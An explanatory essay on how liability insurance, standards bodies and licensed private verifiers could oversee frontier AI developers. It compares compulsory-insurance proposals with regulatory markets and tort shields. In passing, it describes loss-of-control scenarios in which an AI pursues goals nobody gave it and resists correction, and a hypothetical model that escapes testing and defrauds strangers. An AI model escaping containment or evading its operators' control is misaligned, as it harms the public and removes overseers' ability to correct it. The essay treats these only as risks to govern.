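# Insurers, standards bodies and certifiers as overseers of frontier AI

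## How insurance, standards and certification work

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some lawyers, economists and policy researchers want private bodies to help govern these companies. Insurers would price the risk a developer creates, standards bodies would define good practice, and certifiers would check that the developer follows it. Private bodies already do this in older industries. For example, private organisations draft most American fire and building codes. Fire insurance underwriters founded the main one, the National Fire Protection Association, in 1896, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. These codes have no legal force until a state or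 town adopts them, but nearly all states and towns do.

### What a liability policy covers

Liability insurance pays what a company legally owes to people it has harmed. Businesses ordinarily buy commercial general liability insurance, which covers bodily injury and property damage, whether the harm happens on the company's premises or later, through something it sold. *Commercial general liability insurance*, a Texas Department of Insurance guide for business owners, gives the example of a propane appliance that malfunctions and sets fire to a customer's house. The insurer may pay to repair the house but will not pay to repair the appliance, because the policy has an exclusion (wording that removes a kind of loss from cover) for damage to the company's own product. Exclusions can be much wider. Most general policies exclude at least some pollution, and a business whose policy has a "total"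 pollution exclusion is covered for pollution only if it buys a separate policy.

A policy's retention and limit determine how much of a covered loss the insurer pays. The retention is the first part of the loss, which the insured company pays itself, as with a deductible. The limit is the most the insurer will pay. Suppose a company has a retention of $1 million and a limit of $10 million above it, and a court orders it to pay $25 million. The company pays the first $1 million, the insurer pays the next $10 million, and the company is responsible for the remaining $14 million. It may have bought excess insurance, which starts to pay once the first policy's limit is reached. If it has neither excess insurance nor enough money of its own, its victims are not fully paid, and lawyers call the company judgment-proof.

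Liability insurance covers only what the insured legally owes. If no court would hold a company liable for a harm, its insurer owes the victims nothing, however great the harm. Insurers therefore follow lawsuits closely. Baker and Swedloff (2013), in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, note that the usual contract gives the insurer the right to defend a claim and to decide, without the insured's consent, whether to settle it, since the money at stake is the insurer's. Policies for large organisations are the exception.

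A policy typically runs for a year. At renewal the insurer can raise the price, add an exclusion or decline to renew. In Texas a licensed insurer must give 60 days' notice of non-renewal and explain the decision in writing, but that rule does not apply to "surplus lines" insurers, which take on business that licensed insurers have turned down. An "occurrence" policy covers injuries that happen during the policy year, even if the claim arrives long after the year ends. A "claims-made" policy covers only injuries that both happen and lead to a claim within the period, so a company that loses such a policy also loses cover for past injuries that have not yet led to claims, unless it pays extra for an extension.

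Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance. NAIC's *Reinsurance* (2024), a briefing from the association of American state insurance regulators, explains that passing part of its risk to a reinsurer lets an insurer write more business and protects it against catastrophes. Reinsurers can then pass risk to other reinsurers. The Griffith Insurance Education Foundation's *Beyond the Basics* (2026) cites a figure from the broker Aon that puts the capital of all the world's reinsurers at $790 billion at the end of March 2026. That capital backs every reinsured risk at once, including hurricanes and earthquakes.

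Instead of using an outside insurer, a company can set up a captive, which is an insurer that it owns, or join with others in its trade to own one jointly, which is called a mutual. A captive leaves the risk with the company's shareholders, except for whatever part the captive reinsures. In a mutual, each member has a stake in how careful the other members are.

### How an insurer sets the price

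In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) asked American insurance professionals to imagine an insurer with 1,000 homeowners as customers. Each house had a 1 percent chance each year of a serious fire, which would cost $100,000. The expected loss per house was therefore 1 percent of $100,000, or $1,000 a year. Actuaries call the part of the price that covers expected claims the pure premium.

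The insurer also has to pay its staff, its sales agents and its investors. Frees, Garrido and Sahasrabuddhe give the standard formula in *Premium Foundations*, a chapter of an actuarial textbook:

Premium = (pure premium + fixed costs) ÷ (1 − variable cost rate − profit rate)

Variable costs, such as sales commissions and premium taxes, rise with the premium, so they go in the denominator as a share of it. If fixed costs are $50 a house, variable costs are 25 percent of the premium and profit is 5 percent, the owner pays $1,050 ÷ 0.70, or $1,500. The profit goes to whoever supplied the insurer's capital, the reserve that pays claims in a year when premiums fall short. Riskier kinds of business need more capital behind each dollar of premium, so insurers add a larger percentage for profit.

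People may pay $1,500 to insure against an expected loss of $1,000. Abraham (2015), in *Risk Aversion, Insurance Insurance, and the Limits of Regulation*, gives the usual explanation, that people prefer a small certain loss to the chance of a large one. Big companies need this protection less because they can absorb substantial losses. They often buy insurance anyway, for the insurer's skill in handling claims or because, as CSIS points out, business customers routinely turn away suppliers who cannot show that they are insured.

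The insurer can accept the bargain because it holds many such risks. For one house, the standard deviation of the yearly loss (a measure of how far results typically stray from the average) is about $9,950, ten times the expected loss. Across 1,000 houses that burn independently, the insurer expects ten fires, give or take about three, and the standard deviation per house drops to about $315. This drop depends on the fires being independent. If one wildfire can burn the whole street, a larger pool does little to steady the result.

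Some variation remains even in a good pool, so insurers add a charge for uncertainty. *Premium Foundations* lists several rules for setting this charge. One adds a fixed percentage to the expected loss, and another adds a multiple of the standard deviation. Both rules assume that the insurer knows the odds, as it nearly does for house fires. Actuaries usually use three to seven years of claims, remove exceptional losses, and add an allowance for catastrophes based on specialists' models.

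Insurers charge more when they are unsure of the odds. In the survey by Cabantous and colleagues, which 80 people completed in 2008, about two-thirds of them actuaries, respondents saw one of three versions of a fire risk and gave the lowest premium they would accept before running costs were added. The average was $1,137 when two modelling firms agreed on a 1 percent chance of fire. It was $1,614 when the firms agreed only on a range from 0.5 to 2 percent, and $1,479 when one firm was sure of 0.5 percent and the other of 2 percent. Part of the increase reflects a higher expected loss, $1,250 at the range's midpoint of 1.25 percent, and the rest is a charge for uncertainty. With the same costs as before, the formula turns $1,137 into a premium of about $1,700 and $1,614 into nearly $2,400 for the same house. The contracts were hypothetical and respondents didn't have to compete for customers,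 so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

### Moral hazard, adverse selection and the insurer's tools

Two problems come with almost any insurance. The first is moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care once someone else will pay for the loss. A homeowner with full cover has less reason to replace old wiring. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that the size of the problem depends mostly on the limit, because the more the insurer will pay, the less the insured stands to lose. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks. Two nonprofits supported the research and the company did not fund it.)

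Adverse selection occurs when the people most likely to suffer a loss are also the most likely to buy insurance. Suppose a fire causes a $100,000 loss, and half the houses have a 0.5 percent chance of fire while the other half have a 1.5 percent chance. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it charges everyone the average expected loss of $1,000, ignoring its own costs. That is twice the expected loss for owners of the safer houses, so some of them drop out. The remaining customers disproportionately own the riskier houses, which have an expected loss of $1,500 each, so the insurer loses money, raises its price and drives out more owners of safer houses. Abraham observes that fear of a large loss keeps some careful owners insured, so this cycle does not always continue until only the riskier houses are left.

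Insurers have a common set of tools against both problems:

- A deductible or other retention leaves the customer with something to lose, and a low limit does the same at the other end of the scale.
- Risk-based prices give the owner of a safer house a lower premium. That rewards care and keeps good risks in the pool, provided the insurer can tell them from bad ones.
- Inspection supplies the information. An insurer may send an engineer before it quotes a price, or monitor the customer during the year.
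- Conditions of cover oblige the customer to do particular things, such as keeping a sprinkler system in working order. A customer who breaks the terms may find that the insurer refuses the claim.
- Refusal to insure is the bluntest of them, and it bites hardest where a law, a lender or a customer insists on cover.

Baker and Swedloff sort what liability insurers do into seven categories: pricing, choosing customers, wording contracts, handling claims, advising on loss prevention, doing research and education, and dealing with public regulators, which sometimes includes lobbying for stricter safety rules. They describe all this as a kind of regulation, but add that insurers also have other motives for it. Much of the later argument uses Trout's test, under which insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when the insurer's efforts to reduce losses outweigh the carelessness that the cover encourages.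 Researchers agree that this sometimes happens, but disagree about how often and under what conditions.

### Standards, audits, certificates and accreditation

Writing a standard and certifying that a company meets it are separate jobs, done by different organisations. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, publishes standards such as ISO 9001, which covers how a company manages quality. ISO says it develops standards but leaves certification to outside bodies, so a company that advertises itself as "ISO certified" has not been certified by ISO.

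| Activity | Who does it | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a standard | A standards body, through committees of experts | The body's members, buyers of the documents, and the experts' employers |
| Auditing against it | The company's own staff, a customer, or an outside auditor | Whoever orders the audit |
| Certifying the result | An independent certification body | The company that wants the certificate |
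| Accrediting the certifier | Usually a national accreditation body | The certifier |

A standard is a published set of requirements, voluntary unless a law or a contract adopts it. An audit determines how far a company meets those requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which sets the official vocabulary, distinguishes audits by the auditor's interest in the outcome. An audit is first-party if the company checks itself, even if it hires a consultant to do the work under its control. An audit by a customer, or by anyone else with a user's interest, is second-party. Only an auditor who is independent of the company and has no such interest counts as a third party. Regulators count as second parties in this vocabulary because they act for the people who use the product.

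Certification is a third party's statement that a product, system or organisation meets specified requirements. A company's own statement to that effect is called a declaration. A certificate's scope may be limited to one factory or line of business, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate if later checks find problems. Certification provides assurance but is not in itself a legal guarantee. Its value also depends on what the standard covers, because a company can fully meet a standard that doesn't address the risk a buyer is concerned about.

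An accreditation body examines certifiers and attests that they are competent, impartial and consistent. Accreditation is optional in most settings. ISO recommends that certifiers follow the international rules for certification but lets each one decide whether to seek accreditation, and a certifier without it may still be a good one. Since 1 January 2026, Global ACI (2026) has coordinated accreditation bodies internationally. It took over from two older organisations, one for certifiers and one for laboratories.

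Certifiers ordinarily don't need a government licence. A company chooses its certifier from several and pays it, and the certifier decides whether to have its own work checked. Proposals for AI often change this, most directly by having government license the private checkers, which are then called independent verification organizations.

### Catastrophic harm, and who would suffer it

Most of the damage that people now attribute to AI is of a familiar size. Courts have fined law firms for citing cases that a chatbot made up, and job applicants complain of discrimination by software that screens résumés. Catastrophic risk, by contrast, is the chance of mass death, or of losses in the many billions of dollars or more, from one event or linked series of events. Econofact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) lists possibilities that worry many experts, including AI helping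 malicious people develop cyber, biological or chemical weapons, and autonomous agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) causing physical harm.

Three kinds of event come up most in the debate over insurance and certification. In a large-scale cyberattack, criminals or a hostile state would use a model to find and exploit weaknesses in software that hospitals, banks or power companies depend on. In a biological attack, a model would give the attacker missing knowledge about how to make or spread a dangerous pathogen. In a loss of control, an AI system would pursue goals nobody gave it, and its operators would be unable to stop or correct it. Loss of control has never happened at a catastrophic scale, and researchers disagree widely about how likely it is.

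In all of these, most victims would be strangers to the developer. A business that buys access to a model has read a contract, can demand better terms and can move to a rival after a bad experience. Economists who study liability treat harm to customers, or "product accidents", separately because the developer stands to lose sales as well as lawsuits. Trout argues that this market pressure is much weaker for accidents that hurt outsiders. A hospital patient whose operation is cancelled because of a cyberattack may never have used the model behind the attack, and neither the patient nor the hospital had any say in how the developer tested that model; the attacker may be the only customer involved. The distance is greater still in an epidemic, which can kill people in countries where the developer sells nothing and may never have to face a court.

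## The case for compulsory insurance of frontier developers

People harmed by an AI system they never chose to use have little recourse except a lawsuit, which can recover only what the developer can pay. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurer, conclude that governments should require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, would give insurers the job that several recent bills give to paid safety verifiers, whom he expects to go easy on the developers that hire them. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, based his proposal on US nuclear power, where reactor operators must insure against accidents. His much longer article from December 2025 contradicts that paper on a central point. Trout's employer could gain from a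 mandate, and in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) discloses the job and says he completed the research before taking it.

The idea's best-known supporter is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner who founded the AI safety nonprofit LawZero. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that he wanted governments to require cover for catastrophic outcomes, under a headline about forcing AI firms to buy "nuclear-style insurance". Bengio (2025) was more cautious when he shared the article on social media, calling liability insurance for developers a potentially excellent market-based incentive and "an option worth considering".

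### When the damage is more than the developer can pay

The usual argument for a mandate starts with the judgment-proof problem. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Any award of damages would bankrupt the developer and exhaust its insurance, and beyond that point the company has no financial reason to prevent greater harm. The problem affects prevention as well as compensation, because a company deciding what to spend on safety counts only the losses it would bear.

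Suppose a precaution costs $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent. Expected damage falls from $1 billion a year to $500 million, which saves society more than the precaution costs. But a developer whose assets would fetch $50 billion after the disaster can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss falls only from $100 million a year to $50 million. It therefore declines to spend $200 million a year to save $50 million.

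The precaution is worth 0.1 percent of what the developer has at stake, so it would be worth $200 million only if the developer had $200 billion at stake, four times what this one has.

Compulsory insurance puts the insurer's money at stake alongside the developer's. If the insurer can see the precaution and lowers the premium by the full reduction in expected claims, the developer gains 0.1 percent of the policy limit each year on top of its own $50 million.

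| Cover the developer must carry | Total at stake in the disaster | Yearly gain to the developer from the precaution | Does it spend $200 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 billion | $50 million | No |
| $2 billion | $52 billion | $52 million | No |
| $20 billion | $70 billion | $70 million | No |
| $150 billion | $200 billion | $200 million | It breaks even |

A mandate would therefore have to require about $150 billion of cover to change this decision through price. Trout estimates that no company has more than about $20 billion of commercial cover across all its policies, and he treats that as the limit of what the market can supply. The surplus capital of all American property and casualty insurers was about $1.1 trillion, so covering a single developer for $150 billion would put more than an eighth of it at risk. With $20 billion of cover, the developer would start to buy precautions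 of this kind that cost between $50 million and $70 million a year. It would still turn down those that cost between $70 million and $500 million, even though they would be worth it to society.

An insurer can also refuse to cover a developer that doesn't take the precaution. The insurer with a $20 billion limit saves only $20 million a year in expected claims, but the developer pays for the precaution and, under a mandate, can't go without a policy. This works as long as no rival insurer will waive the condition to win the business.

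The order in which a developer and its insurer pay also affects the developer's incentive to be careful. According to Trout, Weil would prefer cover that starts only after the company has exhausted its own assets. In a $15 billion accident, a developer with $20 billion of cover from the first dollar would pay nothing, and it would have no financial reason to be careful if its insurer could not tell whether it had been. Under Weil's preferred order, the developer would pay the whole $15 billion. The order makes no difference in a $500 billion disaster, because both the developer and the insurer would lose everything they have at stake.

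### What a trillion-dollar valuation changes

A developer with $50 billion is modest by current standards. In a 2025 article, Trout used developers' finances to assess whether a $20 billion judgment, the most that insurers could plausibly cover, would bankrupt them. It plainly would not bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, which each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and a market value in the low trillions. He thought many start-ups would fail, but that OpenAI and Anthropic, which he valued at $300 billion and about $60 billion respectively, might survive by raising more money if their investors remained confident. Valuations have since risen so much that Anthropic, too, is now worth more than a trillion dollars.

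But victims could not collect a trillion dollars from such a company. A share price reflects the profits that investors expect, and a disaster can destroy most of those expectations in a week. Customers leave, and a government may order the models off the market. Trout notes that the start-ups' assets are mostly algorithms, brands and staff knowledge. California law voids non-compete clauses, so staff can leave for a rival, and the algorithms and brands may sell for little in a bankruptcy. Lenders might seize collateral while investors sell what shares they can. A developer worth $1.5 trillion that loses 90 percent of its value has $150 billion left for victims who are owed $500 billion.

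But the owners of that company have still lost $1.5 trillion, some to the victims and most to the fall in the share price. For them the precaution in the example is worth 0.1 percent of $1.5 trillion, or $1.5 billion a year, and they should buy it without any mandate. The owners of a very large developer have a great deal to lose whether the company keeps its value after a disaster, so that victims can collect, or its value collapses. Trout makes a related criticism of the standard judgment-proof model, which counts a company's present assets but leaves out the future profits that its owners would lose in bankruptcy.

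High valuations therefore weaken the premise considerably for the largest developers, at least for disasters of this size. They weaken it less for a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, which cost the United States $16 trillion by the estimate Weil cites. And they matter only if the people in charge take a yearly chance of 1 in 500 seriously.

Trout concluded that insurance could do more good on problems other than judgment-proofness. He says this surprised him, because Weil and his own 2024 paper had both treated judgment-proofness as the main problem. He guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a major accident. The 2026 version again includes judgment-proofness, as one of five problems.

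### Trout's model of when insurance reduces harm

If developers can mostly pay the judgments against them, compulsory insurance needs some other justification. Trout looks for one in a general model of how insurance changes behaviour. He starts from an imaginary company that is rational, well informed and able to pay every judgment. It spends on safety until another dollar of care would prevent less than a dollar of harm. Insurance can't improve on that level of care, and moral hazard could lower it.

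Real companies fall short of this ideal for reasons that Trout calls distortions. If the ideal level of care is 100, distortions might pull a company down to 60. When it buys insurance, moral hazard lowers its care further, to 50. The insurer then inspects the company, sets conditions, prices according to risk and pays for safety research, and these measures raise its care to 75. Trout would call the 15-point gain over the uninsured level a net regulatory effect. If the insurer's work had raised the company's care only to 55, it would have been better to leave the company uninsured.

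He first asks how large the distortions are, since insurance can correct no more than that, and then how much of them an insurer would correct in practice. He attaches no numbers to either. The model can suggest where to look for a benefit and which kinds of mandate are likely to waste it, but it can't show that the benefit would outweigh the cost of the premiums.

### What distorts safety decisions at frontier developers

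The first argument for compulsory insurance concerns competition between developers. Investors in early 2025 valued OpenAI at around 75 times its last annual revenue and xAI at around 800 times, which makes sense only if they expected a few companies to win an enormous market. Several of these companies' leaders have also said publicly that advanced AI could decide humanity's future. Trout argues that such a race leads companies to invest in the safety that customers notice. A developer that stopped its chatbot from making things up would gain sales, but preventing a rare catastrophe that harmed other people would win it few customers. For a start-up that is losing money, falling behind is also a much more immediate threat than a lawsuit, whereas an insurer has no stake in which of its policyholders wins the race.

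Trout's evidence for neglect is suggestive at best. He cites press reports of developers rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning researchers wanted more priority for safety research. The share who wanted "much more" was lower when the question's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions, and Trout infers that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. That inference rests on the wording of an opinion survey, which does not measure what the companies spend.

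Rivals can also copy safety research, so the developer that makes a discovery bears the whole cost, usually years in advance, and shares the benefit with its competitors. Economists expect too little of this research to be done, for the same reason that they expect too little basic science without public grants. An insurer that covered every frontier developer would benefit from the copying, because each copy would reduce its claims. Trout thinks such an insurer would pay for work such as testing models for dangerous capabilities or controlling AI agents that may be untrustworthy. He doubts it would fund wholly new ways of building AI that are unrelated to its customers' existing products.

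Developers also share a reputation. After the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979, regulators and the public turned against the whole American nuclear industry, including operators with good records. Trout expects a disaster at one AI developer to hurt its rivals in the same way. Each developer wants the others to be careful but is tempted to save money on its own precautions. He adds that good intentions would not solve this. If ten well-meaning developers each judge separately whether a powerful system is safe to release, the most optimistic one in effect makes the decision, and adding more developers makes a serious mistake more likely.

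The last main distortion is optimism. Founders of technology companies tend to be more confident and more willing to take risks than other people, and venture capital rewards them for it. Trout suspects a version of the winner's curse. The winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize, and the developer that moves fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Insurers have more practice with rare disasters, and regulators make them plan for such events. European rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive the coming year with 99.5 percent confidence. Overconfident people also buy less insurance than they should, which is one of Trout's reasons for making it compulsory.

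Much of this argument would apply even to a developer with unlimited money, so developers' high valuations do not refute it. But it is harder to establish than a claim about a developer's finances, which anyone can check on a balance sheet, because whether a chief executive underestimates a risk that nobody can measure is a matter of judgment.

### Why catastrophes that harm outsiders

Trout finds that insurers can improve little where accidents are small and frequent. Companies learn quickly from harms that happen every week, customers push for improvement, and existing policies probably cover most of the claims. None of this applies to rare disasters that harm third parties. No company has experience of them, and managers who change jobs every few years can reasonably expect to have left before one happens.

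Trout also expects insurers to work harder to understand the risk. The cheap way to enter a new market is to sell small policies, wait for claims and adjust the price. An insurer that could lose billions in one event can't afford to learn that way, so it has to study in advance how a disaster might happen. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of an insurer's attention.

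This argument is limited because insurance works on accidents. Nobody can insure their own deliberate attack, and Trout accepts that insurers find it harder to reduce losses involving criminals. If someone used a model to help carry out a cyberattack or a biological attack, the developer's policy could cover only the developer's share of the blame, such as for weak safeguards. The insurer could press for better safeguards but would have no influence over the attacker.

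Trout prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays whether or not it was at fault, to a negligence rule, under which it pays only if it was careless. Courts often judge care by what the rest of the industry does. Trout points out that under a negligence rule, a single insurer of the whole industry would therefore have a reason to discourage improvements, because a safer practice at one developer could make all the insurer's other customers look careless. An insurer can also cut its losses by hiring good lawyers, without making anyone safer.

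Trout (2024) set out such a rule for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers alone would be liable, so that insurers could concentrate their capital on a few policies, and the law would cap that liability. He suggested that a cap much above $200 billion would lead developers to do less without making them more careful, but he gives no data for this figure. In the earlier example, a $200 billion cap would make a precaution that halves the risk of the $500 billion disaster worth at most $200 million a year to a developer, although society would gain from spending up to $500 million. In a companion paper, Trout (2024) also proposed a government programme for losses that no insurer could cover. It would charge developers a fee for each large training run.

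### A narrow, deep mandate

Trout thinks lawmakers would probably achieve little by simply requiring AI companies to carry liability insurance. His 2025 article compares two designs.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers, and businesses that use their models | The few developers at the frontier |
| Harms | A wide range, many of them small and frequent | Named catastrophic risks |
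| Limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for failures of critical infrastructure, or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm |
| Acceptable insurers | Any, including pure captives | Only insurers with a high financial rating, and no pure captives |

Under the broad mandate, several specialist insurers would compete. They would exclude catastrophes, divide their attention among many customers and learn what to charge only as claims came in. Instead of buying from these insurers, the largest developers would use pure captives, which insure only their parent companies. Google and Microsoft already have captives for other risks. A captive's managers answer to the parent, so they would take the same view of the AI race and the risks as the company they were supposed to check. Smaller developers, without captives, would have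 to pay whatever the market charged. Trout considers the bar on captives essential for both reasons.

Under the narrow mandate, by contrast, hardly any insurers would want to sell the cover. Trout gathered from conversations with insurers that a few might offer up to several hundred million dollars of it, at a yearly price of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million. At 6 to 10 percent, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which the leading developers could afford if any insurer would sell it.

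Trout sees this shortage as an opportunity for the government to decide what sort of insurer fills the gap. His first choice is a mutual owned by the frontier developers. Members would get any surplus back, so premiums would be lower, and they could lend the mutual their engineers, who know more about the technology than any insurer does. In the 2026 version, he would let the industry try this voluntarily first, with the government's blessing. American law already exempts insurers from much of federal antitrust law but not its rules on boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily shut out a rival developer. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, also favours a mutual, which would enforce standards, review its members' incidents and pool their safety research.

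If the developers could not agree, the government would impose the mandate and compel insurers to offer cover through a joint underwriting association, a pool in which many insurers share a risk that none wants to bear alone. Premiums would be higher and relations less friendly, and Trout uses this prospect partly as a threat. Either arrangement would leave one specialised insurer for the whole frontier. That insurer would keep the full benefit of its research, and no competitor could undercut it by scrutinising developers less.

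In a mutual, however, the developers who want cheap cover also own the insurer. Trout would guard against this by requiring a high financial rating, which the mutual would lose if it charged too little for the risk. A bigger problem is that the cover is small relative to the possible damage. In the example of the $500 billion disaster, a $2 billion policy adds only $2 million a year to the developer's reward for a $200 million precaution. A mandate at Trout's minimum would therefore have to work almost entirely through the insurer's conditions, inspections and research, and an insurer with $2 billion at risk has limited reason to pay for those on the scale that a $500 billion disaster would justify.

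An insurer that can't tell careful developers from careless ones could still charge bigger developers more, based on the scale of their operations and the industries that use their models. Trout thinks this would at least slow the race, because developing and deploying more would cost more.

### How Weil's scheme would run

Under the arrangement Weil describes, a developer would buy an annual policy covering all its operations, rather than a new one for every model. He compares this to workers' compensation insurance, where an employer pays a premium on its estimated payroll and settles the difference at the end of the year. The insurer would set the price from what it can observe before any loss, such as the computing power used in training, the results of capability and safety tests, and how widely the developer deploys its models. It could employ the same specialists as a paid verifier,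 or hire an outside firm to do the testing. Developers whose systems are hard to evaluate would pay extra, which would give them a reason to be more open.

Certain events would oblige the insurer to assess the risk again during the year:

- The developer starts a new frontier training run.
- The developer publishes the weights of a model (the numbers that make up the trained system, with which anyone can run or alter it) after previously selling access only.
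- A model turns out to have capabilities beyond those the insurer evaluated.

Ordinary updates would go ahead under the existing policy while the insurer monitored them. A developer that could not afford its premium would have to slow down or change its plans, and Weil regards that as the system working properly.

The government's role would be small. It would set the minimum cover and hold these insurers to the usual rules on solvency and fair conduct, which American regulators already know how to enforce. No official would have to decide whether a model was safe. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. Buying a policy would not give the developer immunity from lawsuits. Weil thinks Congress could do all this by amending the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026 that would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers.

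Weil concedes that an insurer has an incentive to price risk accurately only up to the amount it can lose. An insurer with $20 billion to lose pays the same amount whether a disaster does $20 billion or $500 billion of damage, so it has reason to charge the same premium for both risks if they are equally likely. For the most extreme risks, he writes, the insurer would have "no more at stake than a paid auditor". He therefore limits the mandate to harms that private capital can pay for, and suggests other tools for the rest, including shared liability among developers, government backstops and punitive damages after near misses.

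His answer is that the same precautions often reduce both insurable losses and the risk of catastrophe. Examples are better security against model theft, stronger containment during testing and closer monitoring of AI agents. He cites a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which safeguards and containment failed in ways that he thinks would also matter in the worst scenarios. The overlap is plausible for security and containment, but weaker for precautions that are useful only against extreme events. The largest developers also pose a difficulty, because they could pay a $20 billion judgment themselves and so have no judgment-proof problem for the insurer to solve within the insurable range. The insurer would reduce risk there only if those companies misjudge it or neglect it under pressure from rivals, as Trout argues they do.

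Weil would also keep "targeted public oversight" of the risks that premiums leave out. He criticises the verifier model because it needs a government with enough expertise to second-guess the verifiers, and he presents insurance as a way to avoid that need. But overseeing the extreme risks would require such expertise too, since officials would have to judge which models could cause a catastrophe too large for any insurer to cover.

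## The case for licensed private verifiers

Weil's insurance scheme would still need expert public officials to oversee the most extreme risks. Supporters of licensed verifiers doubt that governments can hire such experts fast enough. They want government to set a level of safety and license several private bodies to check whether developers reach it. Each developer would choose and pay one of these bodies, and a body that did this badly would lose its licence. The term for these bodies in American bills is independent verification organizations, or IVOs.

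### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed the idea for AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Anthropic is one of the companies that such a scheme would regulate. Their 2023 paper *Regulatory Markets*, which a law journal published in revised form in 2026, begins with what they call a technical deficit. Someone has to turn legislators' phrases, such as "reasonable safeguards", into tests that engineers can run on a model, and revise them when the models change. Most governments have left this to industry standards bodies. That creates a democratic deficit, because engineers who mostly work for the regulated companies end up deciding how much risk the public should bear.

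Private experts can settle some safety questions without any loss to democracy. Steam boilers used to explode on American riverboats, and in 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, wrote safety standards for them. Everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, so Hadfield and Clark see no need for democratic oversight of the details. Fairness in hiring software is different, because people disagree about the goal. Catastrophic risk raises both kinds of question. Everyone wants to keep a model from helping a terrorist make a pathogen, but people can reasonably disagree about how low the risk should be and how much legitimate biology the model should refuse to discuss to reduce it.

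In a regulatory market, government sets the required outcome and licensed private regulators work out how to achieve it. The outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle. Companies must buy the services of a regulator, but they can compare regulators on cost and efficiency and may switch between them. A regulator can write rules and inspect, as a government agency does, or build software that samples a company's systems automatically. It could also collect fines if government authorised it to. Companies aren't supposed to be able to shop for low standards, because a regulator keeps its licence only if it achieves the outcome.

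Competition gives private regulators a reason to invest in better tests. If one regulator needs 20 specialists for three months to test a model, and a rival develops an automated test that gives the same assurance in a week, the rival can charge less and win customers. Hadfield and Clark think AI safety lacks this kind of profit motive, and they cite a 2024 estimate from Georgetown University that only 2 percent of AI research was about safety. They also doubt that government engineers would invent such tools, because governments are not designed to take the financial risks involved, but they mostly assert this last point. Britain set up a government institute in 2023 to evaluate AI models, so private testers are not a country's only option.

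Their example for frontier models concerns biological weapons. Government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A panel of experts would license companies whose work justified "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists or other non-state groups produce listed toxins. The panel would at first judge each applicant's methods against that general principle, then add more specific or numerical requirements as evidence built up. Developers already run or commission tests of this kind, so the scheme would mainly change who decides whether the tests are good enough.

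The arrangement could also cross borders more easily than a treaty. In another of their examples, seven private regulators use three different methods to check that facial recognition software works equally well for different groups of people. Canada licenses all seven, Japan six and the United Arab Emirates four. A company that hires a regulator licensed in all three countries can sell in all of them, even though the three governments have not agreed on a common rule.

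### A shield against lawsuits

Hadfield and Clark would make companies buy the service. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) builds on their work but makes participation voluntary. A government commission would license the private bodies, and each body would publish safety and security standards and audit its developers once a year. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort claims (civil lawsuits over an injury or loss) arising from customers' misuse of their models. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs, though he wrote that the views were his own.

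The immunity would not protect a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or one whose model escaped from a test and defrauded strangers. Civil rights and consumer protection law would still apply.

Ball starts from how the law treats other basic technologies. People who lose money to telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and nobody sues the power company over a crime committed with a computer. He expects AI to underlie as much of the economy as electricity does. Courts often ask whether a company could have foreseen a harm, and almost anything people do with intelligence is foreseeable in some sense, so he fears liability with no natural limit. Judges and juries with no particular expertise would also write the first safety standards, in whatever order the lawsuits arrived. Ball thinks specialists in private bodies would write better standards, and that advanced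 AI will give them new ways to monitor developers.

Ball adds that only about half of the money from American tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent in the federal programme for vaccine injuries. That comparison doesn't support his plan much, because the vaccine programme replaces lawsuits with payments, whereas he proposes no fund for the victims of misuse.

The immunity would also undercut compulsory insurance. Suppose a customer uses a certified developer's model in a cyberattack that does $500 billion of damage. Unless the developer was at least grossly negligent, it owes the victims nothing. Its insurer owes nothing either, and so has little reason to check the developer's safeguards against misuse. Certification would have to provide almost all the oversight that Weil and Trout assign to insurers. Ball mentions a compromise that avoids much of this conflict,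 in which the immunity stops at, for example, $500 million of property damage, with weaker protection or none above that level.

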